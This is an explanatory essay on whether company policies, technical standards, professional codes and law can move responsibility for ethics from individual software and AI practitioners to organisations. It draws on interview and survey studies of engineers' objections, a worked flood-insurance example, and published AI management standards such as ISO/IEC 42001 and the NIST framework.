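# Can standards, laws and policies shift responsibility for ethics from individual practitioners to collectives?

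## The claim that rules can carry responsibility for ethics

Software and AI systems can treat people unfairly, expose their private information or help a customer do harm. Much of the advice on preventing this is aimed at practitioners, the people who design, build or test such systems. Courses and codes of conduct urge engineers to notice ethical problems and speak up, and researchers have produced many checklists and workshops to help them. A different proposal relies on rules set by a collective, meaning a group that can hold duties or act together. If a company, a profession or the state sets requirements for a product in advance, the duty to prevent harm might rest with that collective rather than with whichever employee happens to notice a problem.

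Richmond Wong (2025) opens his version of the proposal, in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, with a conversation from 2018. A woman he calls Francine worked on user experience at a large company that sold business software. She and some co-workers learned that one of the company's clients was involved in harms against migrant families trying to cross international borders. The client wanted help improving its installation of the software, and Francine and a colleague drafted a letter saying that the work violated their personal values. Her manager seemed supportive, but a chief officer's answer amounted to "do your job". The officer warned that turning this client away would "open a can of worms", because anyone might then stop work over personal values. Management hired an outside contractor to help the client.

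Francine was glad to be out of it but frustrated that the arrangement did nothing about the harm. Wong was struck that Francine had done everything ethics training recommends, identifying the issue and voicing her concern, and almost nothing changed. This is one employee's account of one dispute, without management's side. Wong treats the kind of problem as typical, though perhaps not its seriousness, and cites several studies that found the same lack of power, including one by Ali and colleagues on ethics workers in technology companies.

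### From better tools to better rules

Wong criticises his own field, human-computer interaction, for responding to ethical problems mostly by designing tools for individuals. A typical example is the Ethical Explorer Pack, a deck of cards from the Omidyar Network, a US social change venture, that maps "risk zones" such as addiction and algorithmic bias. Hudáková (2020), in *Ethics in tech*, cites a survey in which 78 per cent of technology workers said they would like practical resources for thinking about the impact of their products. Wong accepts that tools are useful, but objects that their makers imagine a user who can choose a different design once aware of a problem. Francine had already named the harm, which is the step the cards might have helped with.

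Wong proposes working on infrastructure, a term from science and technology studies for the social, political and technical arrangements that allow a system to function. The internet, for example, needs technical standards and laws about who may use which wires and frequencies, as well as cables and data centres. Software production relies on privacy and security reviews before a release, performance evaluations, and the disclosures that a listed company makes to its investors. Since people wrote these procedures and can change them, Wong wants researchers to spend some of their effort on standards committees, policy work and redesigning procedures inside companies, alongside the more familiar work of making tools and building communities among sympathetic employees.

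Wong supports his argument with examples, but he does not follow any product through a change of rules to see whether it comes out differently. He also cautions that standards and laws have politics of their own, since not everyone gets a say in drafting them, and that practice can differ from the written rules. Like Wong, Information Matters' *Why is design ethics still stuck* (2026) rejects placing responsibility solely on designers, because organisations and wider economic and political structures also shape what they make.

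Wong credits design researcher Danny Spitzberg's 2023 article, *Creating Standards: Our Secret Job as Researchers*, with the stronger idea that shared standards for addressing values and ethics can shift responsibility from individuals to a broader collective. Spitzberg had already expressed this idea in a talk, which he summarized for a mailing list in *On standards* (2022), writing that researchers do their best work "by focusing less on ethics and more on 'standards'".

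This position rests on a view about power. Spitzberg's essay with Yindi Pei for the Design Justice Network's *From the Desks of Principles at Work* (2022) discusses the "ethics owner", a name that the researchers Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf gave to employees charged with ethics inside technology companies. In Spitzberg and Pei's view, such a person bears all of the duty to improve policies or operations but has no power to do so. *Why Design Research is Stuck* (Spitzberg and Obuobi, 2024) extends the complaint to the trade in ethics products. Spitzberg estimates that he has seen 100 or 150 of them, from checklists to workshops, and says that none mentioned power. He says that designers "need power" and that discussing ethics will not change the profit incentives that drive production.

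In 2020 he and his colleagues ran a survey and a set of workshops with around 80 people, and concluded that design collaborations that influence production focus more on decision-making power than on ethics. Most of the strategies participants suggested were about the organisation, such as mapping who has a stake in a decision and finding the gatekeepers. A minority suggested checklists or book clubs, nearly always as a way to win over peers. The Design Justice Network's *Professionalized workplaces and design justice* (2020) adds that 16 design students realised by the end of a session that interns and employees need "power in numbers" to make management do the right thing.

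The workshops' findings are decent evidence of where practitioners think decisions get made, but weak support for standards in particular. Identifying who controls a decision is different from writing a rule that binds them, and "power in numbers" sounds more like a case for unions than for standards. The workshops also collected proposals but could not show which of them work.

### Four steps, each of which can fail

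Put in order, the claim that rules can carry responsibility runs as follows.

1. The individual practitioner lacks the power to change what the employer builds.
2. A rule can settle the ethical question in advance.
3. The rule binds someone who does have the power.
4. The rule thereby relieves the individual.

The premise about power holds for Francine, but not for everybody. Hudáková interviewed Nicolas Esneault, a web developer at the French ride-sharing company BlaBlaCar, who had spent several years pressing for changes that would let blind people use the site. He too felt he lacked the standing to tell colleagues what to do. But he ran workshops and tutorials, won over his managers, and by October 2020 his team was completing a detailed analysis of the accessibility gaps. Nobody had to give up a paying client to do this, which may explain most of the difference between his case and Francine's.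 Moss, whom Hudáková also interviewed, points out that elite technology workers earn well and can take their skills to another employer, so some of them can object without much fear. He also raises a problem that more power would not solve. Somebody writing a computer vision program may not know that the employer is building it into a military application, and so cannot object to that use.

A written policy on which clients the company accepts would have served Francine better than her letter did in one respect. The officer worried that personal values differ from one employee to the next, and a policy would have let Francine appeal to the company's own criterion. But someone would have had to draft a criterion that excluded this client. A ban on serving lawbreakers would not cover harmful conduct that is legal, and a policy of serving every lawful customer would have settled the matter against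 her. Many of the documents Wong discusses are not meant to settle such questions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for human-centred design describes a process. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, sets out ways of assessing risk and specifies which kinds of people to include. A company could follow both carefully and still take the client. Wong adds that the wording of a rule can turn a moral question into a legal, engineering or design question, and so determine whose expertise counts.

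Whether a rule can carry responsibility for ethics depends largely on whom it binds. If Francine's company had adopted a policy allowing employees to decline work on grounds of conscience, her manager would have had to find someone else for the job, and a contractor would still have done it. To prevent the harm, a rule has to bind the people who choose the clients. Moss makes the same point about the industry at large, arguing that top executives should be accountable for a company and that society cannot ask "people working at the level of code" to be responsible for a sales deal made by their superiors.

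Even a rule aimed at the right people may go unused. Spitzberg describes helping ride-hailing drivers in California, where employment law already gave workers a way to claim unpaid wages. Filling in a claim took two hours until designers, legal aid workers and drivers cut it to 15 minutes with a web app. Drivers then filed 5,600 claims worth $1.3 billion. Spitzberg says these claims triggered the wage theft lawsuit that California brought against Uber and Lyft in 2020. Using the existing law against the companies took months of organising.

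Wong and Spitzberg differ somewhat on whether rules should relieve individuals of responsibility. Spitzberg, in Wong's summary, would move responsibility away from individuals. Wong writes of rules that "enable" ethics work by giving ethics advocates (workers who press ethical concerns inside an organisation, whether or not that is their job) support for arguments they would still have to make. Practitioners would then remain responsible but be better equipped. Relieving individuals of responsibility also carries a risk. Quartz's *Ethics isn't just for philosophers* warns that when everyone in a system decides a matter is "not my problem", problems pile up quickly. A badly drafted rule could encourage this. If a standard assigns a safety check to "the organisation" without naming a team or officer, each employee can reasonably assume that a colleague is doing it.

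### Four things called responsibility

Neither Wong nor Spitzberg says which kind of responsibility is supposed to shift, and there are at least four kinds. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants. After its release, people discover that it marks down applicants who took time off work to care for children, and several hundred of them have missed out on interviews as a result.

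Task responsibility is the duty to see that something gets done. In this case, somebody should have tested the rankings for this pattern before release. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to others, so when a rejected applicant asks why the company sold the program untested, somebody owes her reasons. Blame is moral fault for the harm. An engineer who saw the pattern and kept quiet may deserve some of it, and a manager who cancelled the test to meet a deadline may deserve more. Liability is the legal duty to pay or bear a penalty for a harm. Depending on the law, a court might order the company to compensate the applicants even if nobody there had behaved badly.

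Rules move task responsibility most easily. The company can require a separate testing team to check every ranking program before release, so the engineer who built the program no longer has to remember the check or argue for time to do it. The same policy can move answerability if it requires a named executive to sign the release and give reasons for it. Liability is harder for a company to shift through its own rules, because legislators and courts decide who must compensate the applicants. Companies can divide the cost among themselves by contract, within legal limits, but an internal policy cannot cancel an outsider's claim. Philosophers dispute whether any rule can move blame, and a new policy does not change what the engineer knew at the time.

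A reform can also transfer some of the four without the others, so it may look like a transfer of responsibility and achieve little. Spitzberg and Pei's ethics owner has received a task without the authority to carry it out. In Francine's case, the task went to a contractor, while the officers who kept the client owed no one any more explanation than before. Moss's complaint that the industry has individualised ethical responsibility is mainly about answerability, and a company does not address it by hiring more people to run checks.

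### Who writes the rule and who enforces it

"Standards, policies and law" also lumps together instruments with different authors. A professional code belongs on the list as well.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company's management | Managers, by withholding approval or disciplining staff |
| Technical standard | A standards body or public agency, usually through expert committees | Nobody by default; a customer, an auditor or a law may demand it |
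| Professional code | An association or community of practitioners | The profession, by shutting out those who break it |
| Law | Legislatures, and regulators acting under their authority | Regulators and courts |

A company policy is closest to the work and can specify even which test a team runs on which day. But the people it most needs to restrain can often waive it. Moss told Hudáková that technology companies "cannot be their own police persons" and need some outside accountability. Many of their employees seem to agree. In a survey of British technology workers that she cites, 45 per cent thought their sector had too little regulation.

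Technical standards come from outside the firm but are usually not binding on their own. NIST's framework is voluntary, so its recommendation to involve user experience experts helps only in companies that choose to follow it.

A professional code has force where the profession controls something its members need. For example, *Shaping Ethical Computing Cultures* (Shilton, Finn and DuPont, 2021) describes how computer security conferences use peer review to enforce research ethics. USENIX, one of the field's leading conferences, added a disclosure requirement to its call for papers in 2012, and many of the top conferences in security and network measurement now require an explicit declaration of ethical considerations. Researchers who want to publish there have to comply. Conferences have no such control over Francine's employer, which did not need their permission to serve a client.

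Law is the only one of the four that can bind a company against the will of its management and customers. Spitzberg notes that a 2015 booklet on research ethics from the design firm IDEO refers to human rights, and he says human rights law has many accountability mechanisms outside any project or firm. He finds the 55-page booklet itself closer to marketing, and says that seeing how IDEO selects its clients would be a better way to judge the firm.

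In practice, laws, standards and policies depend on one another. Data protection laws often require a privacy impact assessment, a written study of what a product will do with personal data. Standard frameworks for managing privacy may call for one too, and a company then turns the requirement into an internal procedure with its own forms and reviewers. To an engineer, the procedure looks like company policy, but a manager who wants to drop it may have to answer to a regulator.

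## What happens when one practitioner objects

Francine's letter failed, while Esneault's campaign for accessibility slowly worked. Two cases are too few to explain the difference, but Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected enough in *It's about power* to look for a pattern. They asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were helping to build, what they did about it and what happened in the end. In the summer of 2022, 115 people answered the survey, and 21 of them also gave an interview of around 40 minutes. Most respondents were men living in North America or Europe, and on average they had been coding for 17 years. Only one interviewee was working for one of the largest technology companies at the time. Many of the others built software for insurers, banks, universities, aid groups and similar organisations, which may not have an ethics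 team.

The engineers were given no definition of ethics, so the concerns are their own. They most often raised military uses (17 respondents), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

### From a bug to the whole business

Widder and colleagues sorted the concerns by how much of the employer's plans each one called into question, and they describe four levels.

| What the concern is about | A case from the interviews | What would resolve it |
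|---|---|---|
| A bug | Wrong data in software that simulates construction cranes | Somebody corrects the error |
| A feature | A manager wants an app to show where workers are at all times | The manager drops or redesigns the feature |
| A whole product | A client wants a model that finds people likely to take on unsustainable debt | The firm gives up the contract |
| The organisation's reason for existing | The company makes payday loans | The company closes or changes its business |

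The wider the concern, the harder it was for one person to resolve, mainly because addressing a wider concern requires the employer to give up more. A company usually wants its software to work, so it has reason to accept an engineer's bug report. Objecting to a feature means telling the manager or client who asked for it that they were wrong. When the concern is about a whole product, better engineering doesn't help. The consultant who had to find people likely to take on unsustainable debt could have made the model more accurate, but that would only have served the lender better.

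Broader objections also have to be decided higher in the organisation. An engineer can often correct an error herself, and a project manager can drop a feature, but executives and owners decide whether to give up a contract or a line of business. When the objection is to the business itself, there may be nobody worth asking. One interviewee who worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender objected to the business but not to the task. The interviewee expected that a threat to quit would get the answer "Alright, leave, I guess."

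Widder and colleagues based this pattern on what people told them and did not count how many objections succeeded at each level. The scope of a concern also does not explain every outcome. A developer of virtual reality software suggested offering more skin colours and letting people operate the program with one hand, as a well-known product already did. Her company turned down this modest request because "nobody asked for it".

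### Fixing, bargaining, refusing and leaving

Engineers often began by proposing a technical fix. The interviewee whose boss wanted to track workers pointed out that most of them would install the app on their own phones. He proposed a geofence, a virtual boundary around the work site, so that tracking would switch off when they left. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the change because it was too much work. The engineer had persuaded his manager on the ethics but lacked social power, the ability to get others to commit resources, change a plan or stop a project.

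Others bargained, usually by linking the concern to something the employer already cared about, such as profit or the product's success. One interviewee said that the "ethics wins" he had seen were really marketing concerns. Appealing to the employer's stated values could go badly. A man working in humanitarian aid worried that nobody was properly vetting the employers in a job-matching app. Quoting the organisation's own code of ethics, he asked senior managers either to spend more on investigating or to slow the project down. A director told him that his contract protected him from dismissal, but that the aid sector was small and his career in it was "pretty much over".

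Some respondents refused covertly and others openly. One, whose employer wanted a way around spam filters, deliberately built a bypass that worked poorly. Another only pretended to do the assigned task. Some asked for a different project, which is easier for senior staff and in firms with plenty of other work. One company had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use. Such a policy does for employees what a conscience rule would have done for Francine, but neither necessarily stops the project. A respondent who moved to other work wrote that he had not contributed to the project but had not stopped it either.

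Practitioners usually resigned only after a manager had rejected a fix or an appeal to executives had failed. Many who left doubted that leaving had changed anything, because the employer could replace them. One respondent turned down a contract on ethical grounds, and the company gave it to someone else. He later felt that it would have been more ethical to take the contract and do a bad job. Widder and colleagues also cite the data analysis company Palantir, which continued its contract for US immigration enforcement although its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that some of his favourite employees had left over the work.

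### Money, visas and a friendly boss

Widder and colleagues found that the freedom to object, which Moss attributes to elite technology workers, depends heavily on circumstances outside work. Respondents with savings, few debts or nobody to support found it easier to act. One interviewee could afford to act because he had life insurance money from his father's death. People with children or medical conditions described convincing themselves that they had no choice.

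Immigration status can make leaving a job much riskier. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which depend on having a job. Those who lose their jobs have a short time to find another before they must leave the country, and may take whatever is available. No company standard for the product can remove this risk, but a standard that settles the question in advance might mean the employee doesn't have to take it.

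Respondents said that hostile or hierarchical managers kept people quiet, but a few said that a friendly boss had also made it harder to object. One interviewee found it easier to object when working remotely, because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion of him.

Much of the pressure on practitioners comes from whoever pays for the software. Consultants said that winning the next contract depends on the client's goodwill. One interviewee recalled a former employer selling user data to advertisers when it urgently needed revenue. Charities face pressure too, from donors whose aims may differ from those of the people the charity serves.

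Objecting can also harm a practitioner's health, whether or not the product changes. One engineer, who quit several jobs over ethical concerns, described vomiting in the car park before going in to work. Another spent weeks in bed with depression after his managers dismissed his concerns.

### When objecting is the job

Most of these engineers raised concerns on top of their normal work. A company might hope to solve this problem by hiring people to raise them full time. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied people in such jobs, drawing on 25 interviews and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Most of the interviewees did, or had done, responsible AI work, meaning company efforts to make AI systems fair, safe, transparent and accountable. Four worked in machine learning without that focus and gave a sense of how colleagues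 saw the ethics staff. The technology and consulting firms in the study ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands.

Ali and colleagues call what they found decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does. Staff may ignore a policy, or they may follow it without getting the result it was supposed to produce. The researchers think the second problem is especially likely in AI ethics, because fairness is hard to measure and because companies take up ethics under outside pressure while their core business remains launching products.

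Product teams were mostly agreeable and rarely openly hostile. One interviewee, Kate (the names are pseudonyms), said everyone told her they were happy to help. But the ethics staff had no authority to order changes before a launch, and often no budget to collect better data when a dataset was flawed, so they relied on personal influence. Kate learned each team's jargon, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", and presented herself as someone who could help make a better product. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure the right people were in the room when he presented his results. Ayesha said she constantly had to be diplomatic with engineers, because she needed their time but could not take too much of it.

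This kind of work can succeed, but unevenly. Ethics staff focused on the teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that did not. Whether anyone checked a product for bias could therefore depend on its team's attitude, and the least interested teams were the most likely to avoid a check.

Deadlines and targets also hindered them. Product managers, who control a team's time, resisted anything that might delay a launch. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained a model, when changing it was most expensive. James, a doctoral student who interned at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that leaving harmful activity unchecked would cost more money than restraining it. He never saw such proof while he was there, and without it the company carried on as before.

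Reorganisations could undo what influence people had. Large technology companies frequently rearrange their teams, and James had three bosses in a three-month internship. An ethics worker whose allies have moved has to start again with new colleagues, because an understanding between two people usually can't be passed on. A formal requirement can survive a change of manager because the next one inherits it.

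The job carried personal risks as well. Dave had started the AI ethics work at an earlier employer and left when he realised that, if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to become a whistleblower without protection. He thought ethics workers were often too junior for the decisions they had to make. Dave is a white man, and many interviewees believed the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported. Dave's position closely matches Spitzberg and Pei's "ethics owner".

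Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews may therefore leave out the worst stories, though contented ethics workers may also have seen less point in talking. One director denied that there was any problem, saying he had never needed the fairness team because his company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company more than once for racial bias in its algorithms.

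### When one person was enough

Some lone objectors do get what they want. The clearest case comes from Widder and colleagues' interviews. Several high-profile accidents with lifting cranes had made everyone nervous, so the company welcomed a consultant's warning that something looked wrong in the simulations. It launched a large investigation and traced the fault to a data entry mistake.

The same consultant lost a dispute over a feature that could have denied people flood insurance. He had the same skills and willingness to speak up in both cases, so it is hard to blame the failure on poor advocacy. With his warning in the crane case, he showed the company how to get what it already wanted, but in the insurance case he contradicted the client's instructions.

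Another objection succeeded when an engineer working on hospital software gave his manager an ultimatum. He believed that a rushed update would endanger patients, and he told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not put lives at risk for the money at stake. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. He was asking for caution about one release, and the harm he predicted was physical and easy to understand. A manager would have found it difficult to defend going ahead if patients had then died.

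A machine learning researcher persuaded his managers to switch his project from face identification, which works out who is in a picture, to face verification, which checks whether two pictures show the same person. He could think of no use for face identification that was free of ethical problems. He raised these worries, but presented the change as a practical matter, since the team was short of people and verification was easier to build.

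Projects may also have ended after somebody left. The contractor who had proposed the geofence resigned, and later heard that his client had cancelled the project. He thought a resignation can make a client nervous about going ahead because it makes the consulting firm look incapable of managing the work. Another interviewee, who left a project where nobody else had serious software skills, could not imagine the rest of the team deploying the system. Both accounts of what happened next are second-hand or guesswork, so they are weaker evidence than the crane or hospital cases.

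In each success, the employer either already had its own reason to do what the objector wanted, as with the cranes and the face software, or could not easily carry on without that person. None of the successes required a company to abandon its business. Esneault's accessibility campaign also fits this description, but Francine had neither advantage.

The victories may also have been temporary. Widder and colleagues do not describe any of them leading to a rule, so an engineer who faced a rushed hospital update the following year might again have had to threaten to resign.

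### How often objections fail

These interviews cannot establish how often objecting fails. Widder and colleagues recruited through social media, message boards, a blog post on the programming site Stack Overflow and a developer meetup, and people chose whether to respond. Those with bitter experiences had more reason to respond than those whose concerns were quickly resolved. People who never dared to speak, or who never noticed a problem, may also be missing, and no employer gave its version of events. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot establish how common any concern is either.

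Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, come closer to an estimate. In August 2024 and January 2025, they recruited 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They screened them for software experience but not for having a grievance. The 123 who said that their employer's software raised ethical issues then answered questions about what happened next, although a few skipped some.

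- 61 per cent felt that their opinions on ethical issues were valued.
- 25 per cent could rarely or never intervene when they noticed a problem.
- 19 per cent rarely or never gave their view to more senior colleagues.
- 27 per cent said that giving their view rarely or never influenced the final product.

These figures are much more encouraging than the interviews, since most respondents who saw a problem could do something about it at least some of the time. But the survey did not measure how much of the employer's business each concern called into question. An engineer who got a confusing privacy notice rewritten and one who got a contract cancelled would both count as having influenced the product, so the results are compatible with Widder and colleagues' finding that broad concerns are harder to resolve. Respondents may also have overstated their influence, and those bound by confidentiality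 agreements may have held back.

Olson and colleagues also found that people who often gave their views to senior colleagues were more likely to say those views changed the product (a correlation of 0.585, where 1 would be a perfect match). Persistence may make speaking up more effective, but it is at least as plausible that people keep speaking up because their managers listen.

In the survey's most surprising result, women were more likely than men to take ethical issues to senior colleagues, and Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their feedback influenced the product. This looks like the opposite of what Ali and colleagues heard about the risks to marginalised workers. But the sample consisted largely of two groups, 62 white men from richer countries in the Global North and 61 Black women from the Global South. The survey therefore cannot separate the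 effects of race, gender and region.

Olson and colleagues suspect that the region matters a great deal. Their sample included 72 South African practitioners. They point to Ubuntu, a philosophy of shared moral responsibility, and to South African corporate governance, which gives more weight to employees and communities than the American model does. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, lone objectors have low standing partly because of how particular countries run their companies, and better rules could change that. It would also be consistent with marginalised workers facing greater risks in American firms.

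### Who would build it instead

An employer can often get around one developer's refusal by asking another, so the attitudes of other developers matter. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 421 developers in Silicon Valley. More than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. When asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens, 74 per cent said they would still implement such a feature, and 26 per cent said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

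If a manager asked three such developers, chosen at random, to build the feature, the chance that all three would refuse or escalate is roughly 0.26 × 0.26 × 0.26, or 2 per cent, so a single refusal would probably not stop the work. The chance that all three would refuse outright is lower still, because a developer who escalates a concern can end up building the feature anyway. The calculation ignores the influence colleagues have on one another, and one person's objection might encourage the next.

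The 74 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation. The question was hypothetical, the sample was not representative, and people tend to give answers that make them look good, so actual compliance could be higher. On the other hand, building a security feature that could be misused is not always wrong, and some of those who said yes may have seen no serious problem. Over half of the social media employees chose the option of doing the work "without significant objection", wording which suggests that others may have meant to protest before complying.

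Miklian and Hoelscher attribute the compliance to possible job pressure, a sense of duty and the belief that someone else would do the work anyway. Andrew Duca, founder of the tax software company Awaken Tax, told IT Brew that developers now worry more about finding another job if they lose theirs. He also thought high salaries make people willing to overlook a lot.

People looking for their first job should find it easier to turn down an employer, since they have no job to lose. Widder and colleagues found several engineers who chose employers this way, including one who considered moving to another state to get away from defence work. To find out how far computing students do the same, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, surveyed 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Their main results come from the 90 who had graduated recently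 or were in their final year. Respondents ranked six considerations in choosing a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. About two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

The survey then showed examples of a company's record to respondents who had applied there and had also expressed concern about the practice in question. Only 55 per cent said clearly that they were now less likely to apply for jobs there. Canadians in particular wrote of being desperate for any work, while Americans more often mentioned money and career prospects. Many argued that the company would simply hire someone else, which is a fair prediction if most of their classmates reason the same way. Their schools had all taught them ethics in some form.

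The sample is small and self-selected, so the percentages are only suggestive. But they fit other evidence that people often know about a problem without changing what they do. They also give employers little reason to fear that objectionable work will leave them short of applicants.

Abdalla and colleagues argue that students underestimate how much their peers care. For instance, 22 per cent had strong concerns about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1 per cent thought this was the general view in their field. The comparison is not quite fair, because a student could know that a fifth of her peers had strong concerns and still correctly describe the general view as milder. But people do seem to hide such concerns. One student who helped with the study asked not to be named in the acknowledgements, for fear that the association would damage their career.

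## How a company standard takes a decision off one engineer

Urging practitioners to be braver does little if they expect a colleague to do the work they refuse. A company can instead settle the question with a standard before anyone has to object. A standard might have changed the outcome of one dispute that Widder and colleagues recorded, in which the engineer had a workable solution and still ended up leaving.

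The consultant who had raised the alarm about crane simulations worked on another project where the client wanted software that would round down properties' GPS coordinates when assessing whether they qualified for insurance. A degree of latitude covers about 111 kilometres, so rounding down to three decimal places can shift a house's recorded location by up to 111 metres, and rounding down to two can shift it by up to 1.1 kilometres. A house near the edge of an eligible area could therefore be recorded as outside it, and its owner would be unable to buy flood cover.

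The engineer, who had once lost many of his own belongings in a flood, proposed answering "maybe", rather than yes or no, for properties right on the boundary, and having someone check them. The client cut him off, saying she didn't care and he just needed to do it. He was reprimanded for speaking out of turn, and his manager threatened to fire him if he refused the work, so he quit. Afterwards he tried not to get too involved in new jobs, so that he could leave more easily if somebody asked him to do something unethical.

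This is his account, and the client may have had a reason for rounding that nobody was required to tell him. For example, companies sometimes blur locations to protect people's privacy.

### What a standard can settle in advance

In that meeting, the engineer was trying to show that rounding was a problem and to establish how much error was too much and who should decide. He also had to argue for a fix and, when that failed, choose between doing the work and risking his job. A written standard can address each of these matters beforehand. The table gives two invented versions of a standard his consulting firm might have adopted for software that determines who qualifies for a service.

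| What the standard settles | Specific version | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Could rounding or missing data change whether someone qualifies? | Teams should consider fairness. |
| The threshold | If the possible error is larger than the distance to the boundary, the software must return "maybe" and a person must check the case. | Location data should be suitably accurate. |
| The owner | The firm's head of data quality | The project team |
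| The evidence | The team must file test results for 200 properties near the boundary. | The team should keep a record of its discussion. |
| The power to stop | The firm cannot release the software without the owner's signature. Only the managing director can overrule the owner, in writing. | Staff should raise concerns with management. |

With the question in writing, noticing the problem depends less on luck. This engineer may have noticed the danger because he had been through a flood, and a colleague who hadn't might have written the code without considering it. Under the specific version, anyone given the task has to consider the effect of rounding, and nobody can accuse them of speaking out of turn for doing so. They still have to recognise that the question applies, which is harder if the client describes the change as "tidying up the data". The list will also have gaps. For example,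 a question about rounding will not reveal that a flood map is outdated.

With the threshold, the engineer compares a house's distance from the boundary with the largest possible error in its location, instead of arguing about fairness. With three decimal places, latitude and longitude can each be off by up to 111 metres, so the largest possible error is about 160 metres. A house 40 metres from the boundary gets a "maybe", while one 600 metres away gets a yes or no. The engineer doesn't have to persuade the client that wrongful refusals matter, because his firm has already decided that they do.

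Somebody still had to choose that threshold, and the choice involves values as well as geometry. Checking every house within 160 metres costs money, and a firm could save some of it by accepting a few wrongful refusals. The engineer also has to judge whether the original coordinates were accurate, since an error in them would add to the rounding error. If he thinks the threshold is too lax, he has to argue against an official rule, which may be harder than raising an issue on which the firm has no position.

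Naming an owner means the engineer doesn't have to search for someone who will listen. In the real dispute, the client and the manager both told him to get on with the work, and he does not seem to have had anyone else to turn to. As owner, the head of data quality would have to give him a decision. But the owner needs authority over the project's manager, or the firm will only have created another of the powerless "ethics owners" that Spitzberg and Pei describe. The owner also depends on engineers to explain accurately what the software does.

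Without a requirement for evidence, a feature goes ahead unless the objector can show that it will cause harm. When a company standard requires evidence, the team has to show that the feature works properly before release, so the engineer can spend working hours on the tests instead of gathering proof in his own time. He still has some choice over which 200 properties to test, and a team in a hurry could pick the easy ones.

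The power to stop the work matters most for the engineer's job. He could hold up the feature only by refusing to build it, and when he did, his manager threatened to fire him. If a release needs the owner's signature, he can build the feature, report the test results and leave the refusal to someone more senior. The engineer faces a hard choice again only if the owner signs despite bad results, because he would then have to decide whether to go to the managing director or outside the firm.

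### The same meeting under each version

Under the specific version, the client asks for rounding and the engineer replies that his firm's standard requires a "maybe" near the boundary. When she says she doesn't care, he refers her to the head of data quality, who declines to sign. The manager might still be angry, but would gain little by firing the engineer, because a replacement would have to meet the same requirement. This is a large improvement on a situation where a manager only has to find one willing developer.

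The homeowners may be no better off, however. The consulting firm's standard does not bind the client, who can take the contract to a competitor that has no such standard. The managing director might foresee this and overrule the head of data quality to keep the business. The engineer would then keep his job and there would be a record of who made the decision, but the software would still turn people away. Protecting the homeowners would take a standard at the client's own company, or a law that applied to every firm bidding for the work.

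The vague version gives the engineer much less. He says that rounding is unfair, and the client replies that she has considered fairness and finds three decimal places suitably accurate. The wording doesn't settle who is right. The owner is the project team, where the manager outranks him. A note of the meeting where the client cut him off would count as a record of the discussion. He could be worse off than before, because he now shares formal responsibility for a result he can't control, and the file shows that he knew about the problem.

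Vague wording still has some uses. It gives the engineer a document to quote, although quoting a code of ethics backfired on the aid worker who had concerns about the job-matching app. It also covers problems the drafters did not foresee. "Teams should consider fairness" applies to an outdated flood map, which a question about rounding would miss. A sensible firm might therefore keep the question broad but specify who decides and who can stop the release. A named owner can interpret a vague question, but if the standard is unclear about who the owner is, the most powerful person involved will probably decide.

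### What the published standards require

A company that wants a standard for AI can start from several published documents. Three of them differ on what should be done and who should do it.

| Document | Current version | Who it is for | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Any organisation that provides or uses products or services involving AI | Requirements for managing AI across the organisation |
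| IEEE 7000 | 2021, with a joint international edition in 2022 | Organisations of any size that design systems | A process for turning ethical values into design requirements |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 1.0, from January 2023, now under revision | Organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI | Voluntary guidance on managing risk |

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2023) describe their standard 42001 as the world's first for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The wording is the same in several countries, including in India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and in the European version, CEN's *Information technology* (2026), which came out in Slovenia on 7 May 2026.

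Most of the duties in ISO/IEC 42001 fall on the organisation and its top management. Executives must adopt an AI policy and make sure people know who holds which responsibilities and authority. The organisation must assess what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse, document the results, and audit itself at planned intervals. Most importantly for an engineer, designated managers must approve the plan for handling risks and accept any that remain. If the flood software counted as an AI system, a manager would have to explicitly accept the risk of wrongful refusals instead of telling an engineer to proceed.

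But the company writes its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, so it could decide that wrongly refusing one applicant in 100 was acceptable and still conform. The standard also lists 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with risk, such as making sure that a system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment. A company may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. One control requires the company to consider its customers' "expectations and needs", and the client in the flood case could have quoted it in her favour.

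Another control, which calls for a process for reporting concerns about an AI system, might have helped the engineer more. The accompanying guidance recommends opening this process to contractors as well as employees, allowing anonymous or confidential reports, giving qualified staff the power to investigate and resolve them, and protecting people who report concerns from reprisals. A company can adopt the control without following the guidance or explaining why it hasn't. An engineer whose employer advertises its ISO certificate would therefore need to find out which of these protections the company has adopted.

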